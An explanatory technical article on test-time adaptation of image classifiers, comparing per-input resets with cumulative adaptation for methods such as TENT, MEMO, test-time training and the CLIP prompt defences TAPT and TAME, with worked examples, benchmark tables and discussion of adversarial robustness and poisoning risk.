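# Resetting a test-time-adapted model after every input, or letting its adaptation accumulate: accuracy, drift and poisoning

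## What does a model change at test time, and when is the change undone?

Test-time adaptation means changing part of a deployed machine-learning model using the unlabelled inputs it receives for classification. Most deployed models do not change. A developer trains an image classifier on labelled pictures and freezes its parameters before deploying it, so the same picture gets the same answer whatever other people have sent. An adapting model adjusts some of its parameters to each picture or small batch of pictures, around the time it answers. Its operator must choose whether to restore the original parameters before the next input arrives or let the next adjustment build on the last.

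### How a frozen classifier fails

Test-time adaptation began as a response to distribution shift, a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, name covariate shift as the most widely studied form. In covariate shift, the inputs change in appearance but their correct labels stay the same. For example, wildfire smoke can turn a street scene orange, but a car in that scene should still be labelled a car. Accuracy can fall sharply. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, cite accuracies for ResNet-50, a standard image network, of 76.1% on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 18% on ImageNet-C, which has the same photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage.

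Smoke does not choose its victims, but an attacker does. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes the model misclassify it. Formally, the attacker starts from an image x with true label y and looks for the altered image x′ that makes the model's loss as large as possible:

maximise L(x′, y), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The perturbation budget ε limits how far the attacker can change each colour value in an image. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which software rescales to the range 0 to 1, so a budget of 1/255 lets the attacker move each value by one step, for example from 120 to 119 or 121. Nobody would notice the change, but an ordinary 224-by-224 colour image has about 150,000 such values, and the attacker can change all of them at once, each in whichever direction does more harm.

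Researchers therefore report two figures for a classifier: clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share of adversarial examples it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack. In *TAME*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short captions such as "a photo of a cat", using budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. Without any defence, one version of CLIP averaged 7.1% robust accuracy over eleven datasets against an attacker who had no access to its parameters, 4.5% against a standard attack that follows the model's gradients, and 0.1% against AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. A robust accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and budget and, for a model that adapts, whether the attacker took the adaptation into account.

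### The update loop and the reset interval

Nearly every method fits one loop. Call the adaptable part of the model its state, s, and number the inputs x(1), x(2), x(3) and so on. The starting state s(0) holds the values that the developer shipped. When input t arrives, an update rule U combines it with the current state, and the model answers from the result:

s(t) = U(s(t−1), x(t))

prediction(t) = f(x(t); s(t))

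The operator returns s to s(0) after every N inputs, where N is the reset interval. With N = 1, the per-sample reset, the model starts each input from s(0) and carries no adaptation over to the next. With no reset, N is the length of the test stream and adaptation is fully cumulative.

The state can be many things, and the choice matters for how much an update can repair or break. The smallest common choice sits in the batch-normalisation layers of image networks. Such a layer takes one channel of internal signal and computes

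output = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, the normalisation statistics, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. Suppose a channel had mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on the training images, and fog pushes its typical value up to 5. With the old statistics a typical value becomes 3 after normalisation, far from what the later layers were trained on. If the layer measures μ on the foggy images themselves, the typical value goes back to 0. Some methods stop there. Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, describe one called DUA that blends the old statistics with those of each new image, using a weight that decays along the stream towards a fixed floor. Other methods also change γ and β, which together make up less than 1% of a typical network's parameters.

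A larger state might be a learned prompt, a set of extra vectors that the method inserts beside the image or caption while the main network stays frozen. A whole feature extractor, the layers that turn pixels into the features a classifier uses, is larger still. The state can also be stored data rather than network parameters. Niu and colleagues describe AdaNPC, which stores the features of each test image with the label the model predicted for it and classifies new images by a vote of the nearest stored ones, so a wrong label in the store can keep affecting later predictions.

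Momentum is easy to forget when resetting a model. Many methods use gradient descent with momentum, so each update includes a fading average of earlier steps. If an operator restores the parameters but not the momentum, the next update still depends partly on earlier inputs, and the reset is only partial. The reset function in *tent.py*, a public copy of the code for TENT, a method described below, therefore restores saved copies of both the model and the optimiser. Sun and colleagues, whose test-time training is also described below, avoided the problem by setting momentum to zero at test time.

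### Entropy minimisation

The update rule needs something to aim at, and there are no labels. The most common substitute is the model's own confidence, which entropy measures:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the classes c

The entropy H is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and largest when it spreads the probability evenly. For example, a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, might give an image the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its entropy is then 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03, close to the three-class maximum of 1.10. One step of gradient descent on H, with step size 1, applied directly to the scores from which the network computes its probabilities, changes the probabilities to 0.56, 0.27 and 0.17 and lowers the entropy to 0.98.

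An entropy-minimisation step strengthens the model's leading guess whether or not that guess is right. If the guess is "cat", the entropy falls by the same amount whether the picture shows a cat or a dog. The method therefore works only as long as confident predictions tend to be correct. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) gave evidence that they often are, since predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates on corrupted images from the CIFAR-100 benchmark. For a single prediction, however, the objective has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the class that already leads. *Tent* therefore minimises entropy over a whole batch by updating parameters that all the images in the batch share. Sharing makes the trivial solution harder to reach but does not rule it out, and a model that adapts for long enough without a reset can collapse, assigning nearly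 all inputs to a few classes.

### Test-time training, TENT and MEMO

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapts the network with an auxiliary task instead of entropy. During training, the network learns the main task and also learns to predict whether an image was rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Rotation prediction needs no human labels, so the network can also train on it with each test image. This changes the feature extractor that both tasks share, and the network then classifies the image with the changed features. The standard version takes ten gradient steps per image and discards the changes after the prediction. The online version takes one step per image, starting from the parameters left by the previous image.

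TENT (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) removed the need for special training, so it works on a network somebody else has already trained. It takes test images in batches (64 at a time for ImageNet), recomputes the normalisation statistics on each batch, and takes one entropy-lowering step on the scales and shifts. By default, the changes to the scales and shifts accumulate for as long as images keep coming. Unlike the loop above, TENT makes its predictions before the gradient step to save computation, so the predictions for each batch use its own statistics but the scales and shifts left by earlier batches.

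*MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) adapts the model to one image at a time. It makes many altered copies of the image, such as crops and colour changes, averages the model's predictions over them, and takes one gradient step on all the model's parameters to lower the entropy of that average. It then classifies the original image and restores the original parameters before the next one. Averaging before measuring the entropy matters because the model can give confident but conflicting predictions. If it assigns all probability to "cat" for one copy and to "dog" for another, each prediction has zero entropy, so minimising their entropies separately would change nothing. The average is half cat and half dog, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, and lowering it pushes the model towards agreement as well as confidence.

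Because MEMO resets after every input, it has only one image from which to update the normalisation statistics. One image gives a poor estimate of a channel's mean, so MEMO mixes sixteen parts of the training statistics with one part of the image's own. TENT computes the statistics from 64 images and discards those from training.

How much data an update uses and how long the update lasts are separate choices, and Niu and colleagues treat them as separate axes. A method can update on one image and keep the change for a million more, as online test-time training does, or update on a batch of 64 and undo the change immediately.

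### What reaches the tenth prediction

Suppose images arrive one at a time and the method updates the model on each image before classifying it. Which of the first nine images can affect the classification of the tenth?

If the operator resets the model after every image (N = 1), the answer to image 10 depends only on that image and the shipped model. If the operator resets it after every four images (N = 4), the resets fall after images 4 and 8, so image 9 is the only earlier image that can affect the answer. Without resets, all nine earlier images can affect it.

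A toy state makes the amounts visible. Let s be a single running mean, and let each update keep 90% of the old value and take 10% from the new image. The state behind the tenth prediction is then a weighted average:

| Policy | Weight of the starting state | Combined weight of images 1–9 | Weight of image 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| N = 4 | 0.81 | 0.09 (all from image 9) | 0.10 |
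| No reset | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Without a reset, more than half of the state comes from earlier images. This helps if those images were taken in the same fog, because nine foggy images give a better estimate of the fog's effects than one does. It is dangerous if a hostile user sent some of them.

In the N = 4 row, the number of earlier images that affect an answer depends on the image's position in its block. No earlier images affect the answer for image 9, but three affect the answer for image 12, so users who send identical pictures a moment apart can get different answers. With a reset every N inputs, at most N − 1 earlier inputs affect any answer, and the average over a block is half that.

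The toy state is a running mean, so the influence of old inputs fades. The first image has a weight of 0.04 by the tenth prediction and 0.01 by the twentieth. Many real states lack this property. TENT, for example, adds each gradient step to its scales and shifts, so the first batch's contribution stays in the sum at full size unless later steps happen to cancel it. That contribution also changes the predictions that determine later steps, so its eventual effect can be larger than its own step. For such a method, only a reset, or some added mechanism that pulls the parameters back, reliably removes the influence of an old input.

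### "Episodic" and "per-sample" in papers and code

Papers often call resetting after every sample "episodic adaptation", but "episodic" has several other uses. Niu and colleagues apply it to any method that resets at the end of some bounded unit, and the unit varies. Under the common single-domain protocol, the experimenter resets the model before each new kind of shift, for example between blurred images and foggy ones. Sreeram and colleagues call the conventional ImageNet-C benchmark episodic in roughly this sense. Each corruption covers 50,000 images, so a model described as episodic can accumulate adaptation over 50,000 inputs between resets.

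In robotics an episode is usually one attempt at a task. *Credit-Guided Policy Improvement for Test-time Adaptive Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) studies agents that follow written directions through a building. It compares continual adaptation with an "episode-reset" version that restores the adapted parameters, the optimiser state and a memory before each journey. Within a journey, each decision can still build on earlier ones. In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Episodic Testing Scenarios*, Hoang instead uses "episodic" to describe a test stream in which the same environments recur, and examines whether a model that adapts throughout can keep working.

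"Per-sample" can mislead for a different reason, the batch size. Facebook's *conf.py*, the settings file released with TENT, has an EPISODIC option that resets the model for each batch. The option is off by default, and the default batch holds 128 images, so turning it on without changing the batch size gives N = 128.

Images in a batch also affect one another through the statistics they share. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) explain in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that changing some images in a batch changes μ and σ at every normalisation layer, which changes the outputs for all the others. The output for the tenth image in a batch of 128 therefore depends on the 118 images after it as well as the nine before it. Wu and colleagues note that methods that adapt to one image at a time avoid this problem because they make independent predictions. Resetting the model after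 every call isolates users from each other only if each call contains one user's input.

In TENT, the reset option also keeps the last gradient step on each batch from affecting any prediction. The code returns the predictions it computed before that step, and the reset at the start of the next call undoes it. At the default of one step per batch, "episodic" TENT therefore makes the same predictions as a model with re-measured normalisation statistics, and its entropy minimisation only adds computing time. Comparing it with cumulative TENT means comparing two methods as well as two reset policies.

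Papers on prompt-based defences for CLIP usually, but not always, state the reset interval more clearly. Wang, Wang and colleagues write that TAME resets its prompts after the current "test sample or batch", so the reader has to find the batch size to know the interval. The same group's earlier defence, in *TAPT* (2024), resets its prompt to the initial state before every test image, and in that paper "reset = N" means a reset after every N images.

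## Why can carrying adaptation forward raise accuracy?

A photograph taken in fog gives only weak evidence about the fog, because the rest of the picture also affects the signals inside the network. A hundred photographs taken in the same fog give much better evidence. Cumulative adaptation can use all of them, while a model that is reset after every input can use only the current one.

### Averaging over a shared shift

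Take again the channel whose mean was 2 on the training images and 5 in fog. The shift is 3, and an adapting model has to estimate it from unlabelled pictures. Each foggy picture gives a reading that mixes the fog with the scene, so a white van pushes the reading up and a dark doorway pulls it down. Suppose these scene effects are independent from one picture to the next and have a standard deviation σ of 1. Variances of independent errors add, so the sum of n readings has variance nσ², and their average has variance nσ²/n² = σ²/n. The typical error of the average, known as its standard error, is therefore

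standard error = σ / √n

One image gives a standard error of 1.00, four give 0.50, 32 give 0.18 and 1,000 give 0.03. The first 31 extra images remove 0.82 of the error, and the next 968 remove only about 0.15. With a reset after every image, the error stays at 1.00 however long the stream runs.

Whether an error of 1.00 matters depends on the size of the shift. In thick fog, the old training value is wrong by 3, so even a single image's estimate is a large improvement. In a light haze that moves the channel by only 0.5, the single-image estimate is typically wrong by twice as much as the training value. An average over n images beats the training value only once n exceeds (σ/shift)², which is four in the haze.

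The square-root rule also requires the scene effects to be independent, but consecutive video frames, for example, show nearly the same scene. If every pair of readings has correlation ρ, the standard error becomes σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n). With ρ = 0.5, the standard error for 32 frames is 0.72σ instead of 0.18σ, and more frames can't bring it below about 0.71σ.

### When the shift changes halfway

All of this assumes that the shift persists. If fifty foggy images are followed by clear ones, the true shift drops from 3 to 0. The table gives the typical error of three estimates in this case: one from the current image alone, a running mean that keeps 90% of its old value at each step, and a plain average of everything so far.

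| Point in the stream | Current image only | Running mean | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 50 foggy images | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 1 clear image later | 1.00 | 2.70 | 2.94 |
| 10 clear images later | 1.00 | 1.07 | 2.50 |
| 20 clear images later | 1.00 | 0.43 | 2.15 |
| 50 clear images later | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.50 |

After the fog clears, the running mean is less accurate than the single-image estimate for ten images and more accurate from the eleventh onwards. The plain average was the best estimate while the fog lasted, but it needs about 100 clear images to match the single-image estimate again. Carrying adaptation forward therefore helps if each kind of shift lasts much longer than the state takes to forget the previous one.

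Sun and colleagues assume that the online version of test-time training suits streams whose shift stays the same or changes smoothly. They tested the smooth case by steadily increasing the strength of added noise over the test set, from the mildest level in their benchmark to the most severe. The online version still made fewer errors than both the frozen network and the version that resets. The effect of carrying adaptation forward is less predictable when past and present inputs have different shifts. When Cong and colleagues adapted a model on one kind of corruption and tested it on another, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Adapting on images with the matching corruption helped most.

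### Test-time training with and without memory

The fullest early comparison of the two policies comes from the test-time training paper. Sun and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, a set of small images in ten classes with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Their baseline was a network trained on both classification and rotation prediction, then frozen at test time. The table compares its error rates at the highest severity with those of the two adapting versions.

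| Test images | Frozen | Reset after each image | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 15 corruptions | 33.3% | 31.0% | 20.4% |
| Fog | 27.5% | 25.1% | 16.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 49.4% | 45.6% | 25.8% |
| Pixelation | 51.6% | 47.2% | 18.1% |
| Unaltered images | 8.1% | 7.9% | 8.2% |

Adapting to each image separately cut the average error by about 2 points, and carrying the adaptation forward cut it by almost 11 more. Carrying it forward did not help on unaltered images, where there was no shift to learn, and helped little where the shift was mild. At the lowest severity it lowered the average error by only 2 points, and in light fog it did slightly worse than resetting (8.5% error against 8.2%).

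The pattern on ImageNet-C was similar. At the highest severity, average accuracy was 14.4% for the frozen network, 16.4% with resets and 33.7% when adaptation accumulated. Glass blur was an exception, with accuracy just below 7% in all three cases. A low starting point cannot fully explain this, because accuracy on Gaussian noise was only 2.1% for the frozen network but reached 26.3% when adaptation accumulated.

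The square-root rule does not explain all of this gain. An estimate of a few channel means barely improves after some hundreds of images, yet on several ImageNet-C corruptions the online version's accuracy was still rising after 50,000. Test-time training changes a whole feature extractor by gradient descent, and each step changes it only a little. Carrying adaptation forward therefore gives it more steps as well as more data. Both versions used the same learning rate, but the online version had taken 50,000 steps by the end of the 50,000 images, while the resetting version never took more than ten before returning to its starting state.

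More steps on the rotation task help only if they also improve classification. Sun and colleagues proved, for smooth convex losses, that a small step on the rotation task lowers the classification loss whenever the gradients of the two tasks point in sufficiently similar directions. The losses of deep networks are not convex, so they also checked the idea on 75 test sets, one for each corruption and severity. The alignment of the two gradients correlated with the improvement from adaptation at 0.93 for the resetting version and 0.89 for the online one.

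### Holding the current image's contribution fixed

In the online results above, the model has barely adapted when it classifies the early images and has adapted well by the late ones, and the reported accuracy averages over both. Before attacking adapting models, Cong and colleagues measured the value of past inputs more directly. They warmed up a test-time training model on a chosen number of foggy CIFAR-10 images, then tested it on 1,000 others. The model took its usual single adaptation step on each test image, classified it, and returned to the warmed-up state before the next one. It adapted to the current image in the same way in every condition, so any difference in accuracy came from the earlier inputs.

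On foggy images, the model scored 71.4% without adaptation and 73.93% when it adapted only to the current image. Warming up on 50 earlier foggy images raised the score to 75.17%, and warming up on 1,000 raised it to 81.9%, gains of about 1.2 and 8 points over no warm-up. Contrast corruption left less room for improvement, and the scores with no warm-up, 50 images and 1,000 images were 83.97%, 84.43% and 88.37%.

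Adapting on fifty images improved accuracy little, which fits the account of many small gradient steps better than the averaging account. Methods that only estimate statistics improve much faster. In the same experiments, DUA, which blends normalisation statistics and takes no gradient steps, raised a different network's accuracy on fog from 64.8% to 76.5% after ten images. *Covariance-aware Scoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models like CLIP. Its method accumulates a covariance matrix, a record of how features vary together, along the stream. Average accuracy over its datasets was lowest in the first tenth of the stream, at 61.5% for one network and 69.7% for another. It rose by about three and two points respectively over the next two tenths, then levelled off.

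Freezing the method's correction after the first image shows how much a single image contributes. On the smaller network, this lowered accuracy from 56.3% to 53.2% on a dataset of textures and from 61.5% to 59.8% on one of cars, but raised it from 89.1% to 89.9% on one of everyday objects.

### A larger batch or a longer memory

A model can average over 32 images by collecting them in a batch, adapting once and resetting, or by adapting to them one at a time and carrying the adaptation forward. Under the square-root rule, both methods reach a standard error of 0.18 after 32 images. With a batch, every prediction uses that estimate, but no prediction can be made until the last image arrives. Carrying adaptation forward avoids the delay, but the error is 1.00 for the first image and falls to 0.18 only at the thirty-second. The batch method requires the shift to stay constant only while the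 batch is being collected.

When methods are compared after the same number of updates, a gain from seeing more images is easy to mistake for a gain from the method itself. Cong and colleagues found that after ten updates on fog, TENT reached over 80% accuracy and DUA 76.5%. But TENT used 200 images per update and DUA used one, so TENT had seen 2,000 images and DUA ten.

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), a benchmark of ten algorithms, runs methods both with resets and cumulatively, so the two can be compared. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) provides a more recent comparison but does not include a resetting version of TENT. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10-C. These come from different networks and settings, and the 2026 figures are for the highest severity.

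| Method | *On Pitfalls* | Guha Majumdar and Saha |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 44.3% | 43.5% |
| Statistics re-measured on each batch, no memory | 27.5% | 20.4% |
| TENT, reset after each batch | 26.9% | not run |
| TENT, cumulative | 21.7% | 18.6% |

In the 2023 benchmark, cumulative TENT made 22.6 points fewer errors than the frozen network. Re-measuring the statistics on each batch accounts for 16.8 of those points, and the entropy step within the batch for another 0.6. Only the remaining 5.2 came from carrying the scales and shifts forward. (With TENT's public code at its default setting, that 0.6 would have been zero, so the benchmark's version presumably lets the gradient step affect the answer.)

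Carrying adaptation forward helped less in the 2026 study. TENT's lead over re-measured statistics was 1.9 points at the highest severity and 1.1 points on average over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. The lead was largest on the hardest combination, severe impulse noise, where the frozen network got 27.1% right, re-measured statistics 63.7% and TENT 67.0%. Guha Majumdar and Saha caution that their ranking of the adaptive methods is not firmly established, and their significance tests compared each method only with the frozen network.

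In another test, one long stream repeated two corruptions after 160 batches of other corruptions. TENT scored 74.4% on Gaussian noise the first time and 76.4% the second, which suggests that some useful adaptation survived the interval. The model with re-measured statistics scored 72.46% both times. Because the two scores match to two decimals, the same images were probably repeated, in which case TENT may have gained partly from having already adapted to them.

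Batch size and memory also interact. Guha Majumdar and Saha varied the batch size on six corruptions and recorded these accuracies:

| Batch size | Re-measured statistics | Cumulative TENT | TENT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 82.3% | 83.8% | 1.6 points |
| 128 | 83.4% | 85.1% | 1.7 points |
| 512 | 83.6% | 84.8% | 1.2 points |

Larger batches gave better statistics throughout but allowed fewer updates, since 10,000 images make about 313 batches of 32 and only 20 of 512. The authors suggest that TENT involves a tradeoff between the quality of each update and the number of updates, but they did not test this by varying the number of steps separately.

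At a batch size of one, whether carrying adaptation forward raises accuracy depends on the method and the network. Sun and colleagues got the resetting version to work with batch normalisation, but the online version failed because the poor statistics from single images did more harm over thousands of steps. Their main results use group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image and so does not depend on the batch. More recent methods use a small memory in place of the missing batch. The method in *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) stores one input for each predicted class, and it had the highest mean accuracy at batch size one in all sixteen combinations of network, protocol and stream order tested.

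*Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) reports that adapting on a single image often badly degrades standard methods such as TENT. Its own method avoids this by estimating from a store of recent features. Because the store carries information from one image to the next, this is not a per-sample reset, although the paper calls the setting episodic.

A larger batch does not always help. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) tested its method on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The method scored 43.53% with one image per batch and 43.59% with 64, against 41.83% without adaptation. The experiment varied only the batch size, so it does not show whether the method would do as well if it were reset after every image.

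### Learning rate and tuning

No single learning rate suits both policies, as the running mean illustrates. Its state moves a fraction a of the way towards each new reading. If the state starts at a shift of 0 and the true shift is 3, then with a = 0.1 the typical error is 0.25 after 32 images and never falls below about 0.23. With a = 0.01, the error is still 2.2 after 32 images but falls to 0.07 after 1,000. The smaller fraction is therefore better in a long, steady stream and much worse in a short one. It is nearly useless with a reset after every image, since the state moves only 1% of the way towards the reading before returning to 0.

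A resetting method therefore needs larger or more numerous steps than a cumulative one, and a comparison that gives both the same settings handicaps one of them. Sun and colleagues allowed for this by giving the resetting version ten steps and the cumulative version one. In preliminary experiments, they found that a single step at ten times the learning rate worked almost as well as the ten. Extra steps can hurt a cumulative model. A survey, *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), cites evidence that TENT does worse in the long run with several steps per batch than with one. The survey also reports that researchers have largely settled on single-pass online adaptation as the standard test, which may be one reason recent papers seldom run a resetting version for comparison.

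An operator cannot try several learning rates and keep the best, because there are no labels to judge them by. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* describes choosing settings as exceedingly difficult, since each batch meets a model that earlier batches have already changed. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) argues that benchmarks that use the test labels to choose settings, as the 2023 one did, overstate what a deployed model would achieve. It tested several ways of choosing settings without labels. None consistently matched the choice made with labels, and the ranking of methods changed with the way of choosing. The 5.2 points that TENT gained from carrying adaptation forward in the 2023 benchmark are therefore closer to a best case than to what an operator should expect. A badly chosen learning rate also harms a cumulative model more, because its effects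 add up.

### The order of the stream

Most of the gains above come from favourable streams. Sun and colleagues always shuffled the test set before running the online version, and Cong and colleagues warmed their model up on the same corruption they tested. Averaging depends on images that differ in content and share only the shift, as they do in a shuffled stream with one corruption.

Real streams often contain long runs of one class. A camera outside a school may see two hundred children and then two hundred cars. During such a run, the average reading reflects the class as well as the weather, and a cumulative model adapts to both. In the 2023 benchmark's tests on streams with correlated order, the cumulative versions often did worse than the resetting ones. Hwang and colleagues therefore keep an input from each predicted class, so that the model's features for classes missing from the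 stream change less.

Images can also have too little in common for accumulated adaptation to help much. Sun and colleagues tested the resetting and online versions on frames from 1,109 separate video clips, using the ImageNet network. The frozen network classified 63.5% correctly, the resetting version 63.8% and the online version 64.3%. Accumulating adaptation added only half a point over resetting, probably because each clip has its own scene, lighting and motion, so adapting to one clip helped little with the next.

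## What happened when the reset interval of a defence was varied?

The gains described so far came from images damaged by weather, noise or blur. Adversarial examples are harder to handle. One research group varied the reset interval of two defences against them, both of which adapt CLIP's prompts. The group presented the first, *TAPT*, at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2025 and released its successor, TAME, in May 2026.

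### How TAPT adapts CLIP to one image

CLIP contains two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector f, and a text encoder turns the caption for each class c into a vector g(c). In *R-TPT*, which describes a rival defence, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) write the probability that CLIP gives to a class as

p(c) = exp(cos(f, g(c)) / 0.01) / Σ exp(cos(f, g(k)) / 0.01), summed over all classes k

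The cosine measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, and dividing it by 0.01 magnifies small differences. If a picture's cosine is 0.28 with the cat caption and 0.25 with the dog caption, CLIP gives "cat" a probability of 95%, since exp(0.03/0.01) is about 20. An attacker who swaps the two cosines raises "dog" to 95%.

TAPT leaves both encoders frozen and changes only its learned prompts. In the best-performing version, each encoder has its own prompt. The starting prompts already provide some defence, because the developer first trains them on attacked ImageNet pictures with their correct labels. Without any test-time change, CLIP with prompts of this kind correctly classified 24.3% of attacked ImageNet pictures and averaged 22.5% on ten other datasets, including pets, cars, textures and satellite images. Ordinary CLIP scored 1.4% and 4.8%. The attack used 100 gradient steps within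 a budget of 1/255.

For each test picture, TAPT then does the following:

1. It makes 63 randomly cropped and flipped copies, which with the original gives 64 views.
2. It classifies every view and keeps the most confident 10%, about six. This removes crops that miss the object, for example.
3. It averages the predictions of the kept views and computes the entropy of that average, as MEMO does.
4. At the layers of the image encoder, it measures the mean and variance of the kept views' features and compares them with two sets of stored values. The developer computed both sets on ImageNet in advance, one with attack-hardened prompts and one with ordinary prompts.
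5. It takes one gradient step on the prompts, classifies the picture and restores the starting prompts.

The loss for that one step is

L = H + α × L_adv + (1 − α) × L_clean

where H is the entropy from step 3. Each alignment term averages |μ − μ*| + |σ² − σ²*| over the layers, with stars marking the stored values. TAPT sets α to 0.5, which has a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose the two stored means for some feature are 1 and 3. A measured mean of 1.5 gives a loss of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, and a measured mean of 2.5 also gives 1, so the loss has no preference between them. A measured mean of 5 gives 3, and the gradient pushes it back towards the stored range. With equal weights, the alignment therefore does nothing to features inside the range that ImageNet supplied and pulls in those outside it.

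Sheng and colleagues object to the entropy term. The entropy of an average splits exactly into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average H of the views + average disagreement with the mean prediction

Here disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. An attacked picture often gets a confident wrong prediction, so it easily passes a confidence filter and distorts the average. Reducing the disagreement then pulls the other views towards the wrong class. R-TPT drops the disagreement part, minimises only the first part, and gives more weight to views that resemble their neighbours.

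In TAPT, the alignment terms may compensate for some of this. A supplement to *TAPT* reports the effect of each loss on attacked ImageNet pictures. The starting prompts scored 21.16%, entropy alone raised that to 38.25%, alignment alone to 28.74%, and the two together to 48.18%. (These figures match the main results for ViT-B/32, the smaller of the two CLIP networks in the paper.)

On the larger network, ViT-B/16, TAPT averaged 48.1% over all eleven datasets at the 1/255 budget, and R-TPT averaged 48.9%. The gap was wider at 4/255, where Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, ran the released code of both defences against a 100-step attack. TAPT averaged 12.3% over ten datasets and R-TPT 37.5%, although TAPT ran on the larger network and R-TPT on the smaller.

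Measurements of TAPT's running time also disagree. *TAPT* reports an extra 0.165 seconds per image for the version with separate prompts, while Kim and Um measured 3.57 seconds per image and 8.87 GB of GPU memory on the same model of GPU. At these rates, a pass over ImageNet's 50,000 test images would take a little over two hours and about two days, respectively. The reset itself adds little time because it only copies a few stored vectors back, and a method that takes one step per image takes the same number of steps whatever the reset interval.

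### What TAME adds

TAME replaces TAPT's single set of prompts with five, which Wang and colleagues call experts. A small network, the router, uses the picture's features to give each expert a weight, and CLIP receives the weighted average of the five sets. For each test picture, TAME adjusts both the experts and the router, then resets them.

Two penalties keep the five expert prompts from acting as one. The first is the average squared gap between each expert's weight and one fifth, which discourages the router from always choosing the same expert. The second penalises experts for pointing in similar directions. TAME also uses 256 views per picture while TAPT uses 64, so comparing the two methods does not isolate the effect of the experts.

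With a single expert, TAME scored 51.24% on attacked ImageNet pictures, close to TAPT's 49.92%. Its score rose to 60.60% with three experts and 61.70% with five, then fell slightly with seven and nine. Most of TAME's lead on ImageNet therefore seems to come from having several experts.

TAME's lead over TAPT is small outside ImageNet. Under the same 100-step attack, TAME beat TAPT by 11.7 points on ImageNet but by only 2.6 on average over the other ten datasets, and it trailed by almost 10 points on satellite images. Under AutoAttack, the two were about level on those ten datasets, at 53.4% for TAME and 53.7% for TAPT.

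### Seven reset intervals

Both papers vary N and report robust accuracy:

| Reset interval N | TAPT, ImageNet | TAPT, average of ten other datasets | TAME, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.92% | 47.85% | 61.70% |
| 2 | 50.20% | 47.91% | 61.93% |
| 4 | 50.69% | 47.91% | 62.24% |
| 8 | 51.14% | 47.53% | 62.51% |
| 16 | 51.49% | 46.39% | 62.68% |
| 32 | 51.62% | 44.50% | 62.76% |
| No reset | 0.48% | 3.79% | 0.14% |

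Neither paper states the attack, budget or network behind its reset table, the order of the images, or the batch size. The settings are very probably the 100-step attack at 1/255 on ViT-B/16 with separate prompts, because the figures for N = 1 agree closely with the main results for that setup. An update after every image seems likely, because the loss uses views of one image. The TAPT column in the TAME paper repeats the earlier figures to the second decimal, so it is a reprint and not a second run.

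The group's interpretation changed between the two papers. *TAPT* presents the table as a sign that accumulating information across inputs can help, but recommends N = 1 because accumulation exposes the model to poisoning and safety matters more than "marginal gains". It does not discuss the bottom row. In the TAME paper, Wang and colleagues call the same pattern a "small but consistent improvement" up to N = 32. They attribute the result in the bottom row to instability under adversarial inputs, possibly caused by error accumulation or poisoning, and keep N = 1 as the default.

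### How quickly the gain ran out

Because the reset intervals are nested, each row of the table can be used to work out accuracy by position after a reset, provided that images at different positions are equally hard on average. If the model updates on one image at a time, the first 16 images after a reset get the same treatment whether the next reset comes at 16 or at 32. The accuracy for N = 32 is then the average of the accuracy for N = 16 and the accuracy on images 17 to 32 of each block. For TAPT on ImageNet, the latter must be about 2 × 51.62 − 51.49 = 51.75%.

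| Position after the reset | TAPT, ImageNet | TAPT, ten other datasets | TAME, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 49.9% | 47.9% | 61.7% |
| 2nd | 50.5% | 48.0% | 62.2% |
| 3rd–4th | 51.2% | 47.9% | 62.6% |
| 5th–8th | 51.6% | 47.2% | 62.8% |
| 9th–16th | 51.8% | 45.3% | 62.9% |
| 17th–32nd | 51.8% | 42.6% | 62.8% |

On ImageNet, both methods made nearly all of their gains by the eighth image. On the other datasets, accuracy was already falling between the fifth and eighth images, and by the second half of a 32-image block it was 5 points lower than just after a reset. The average for N = 32 understates this decline because it includes the early positions, where accuracy was higher.

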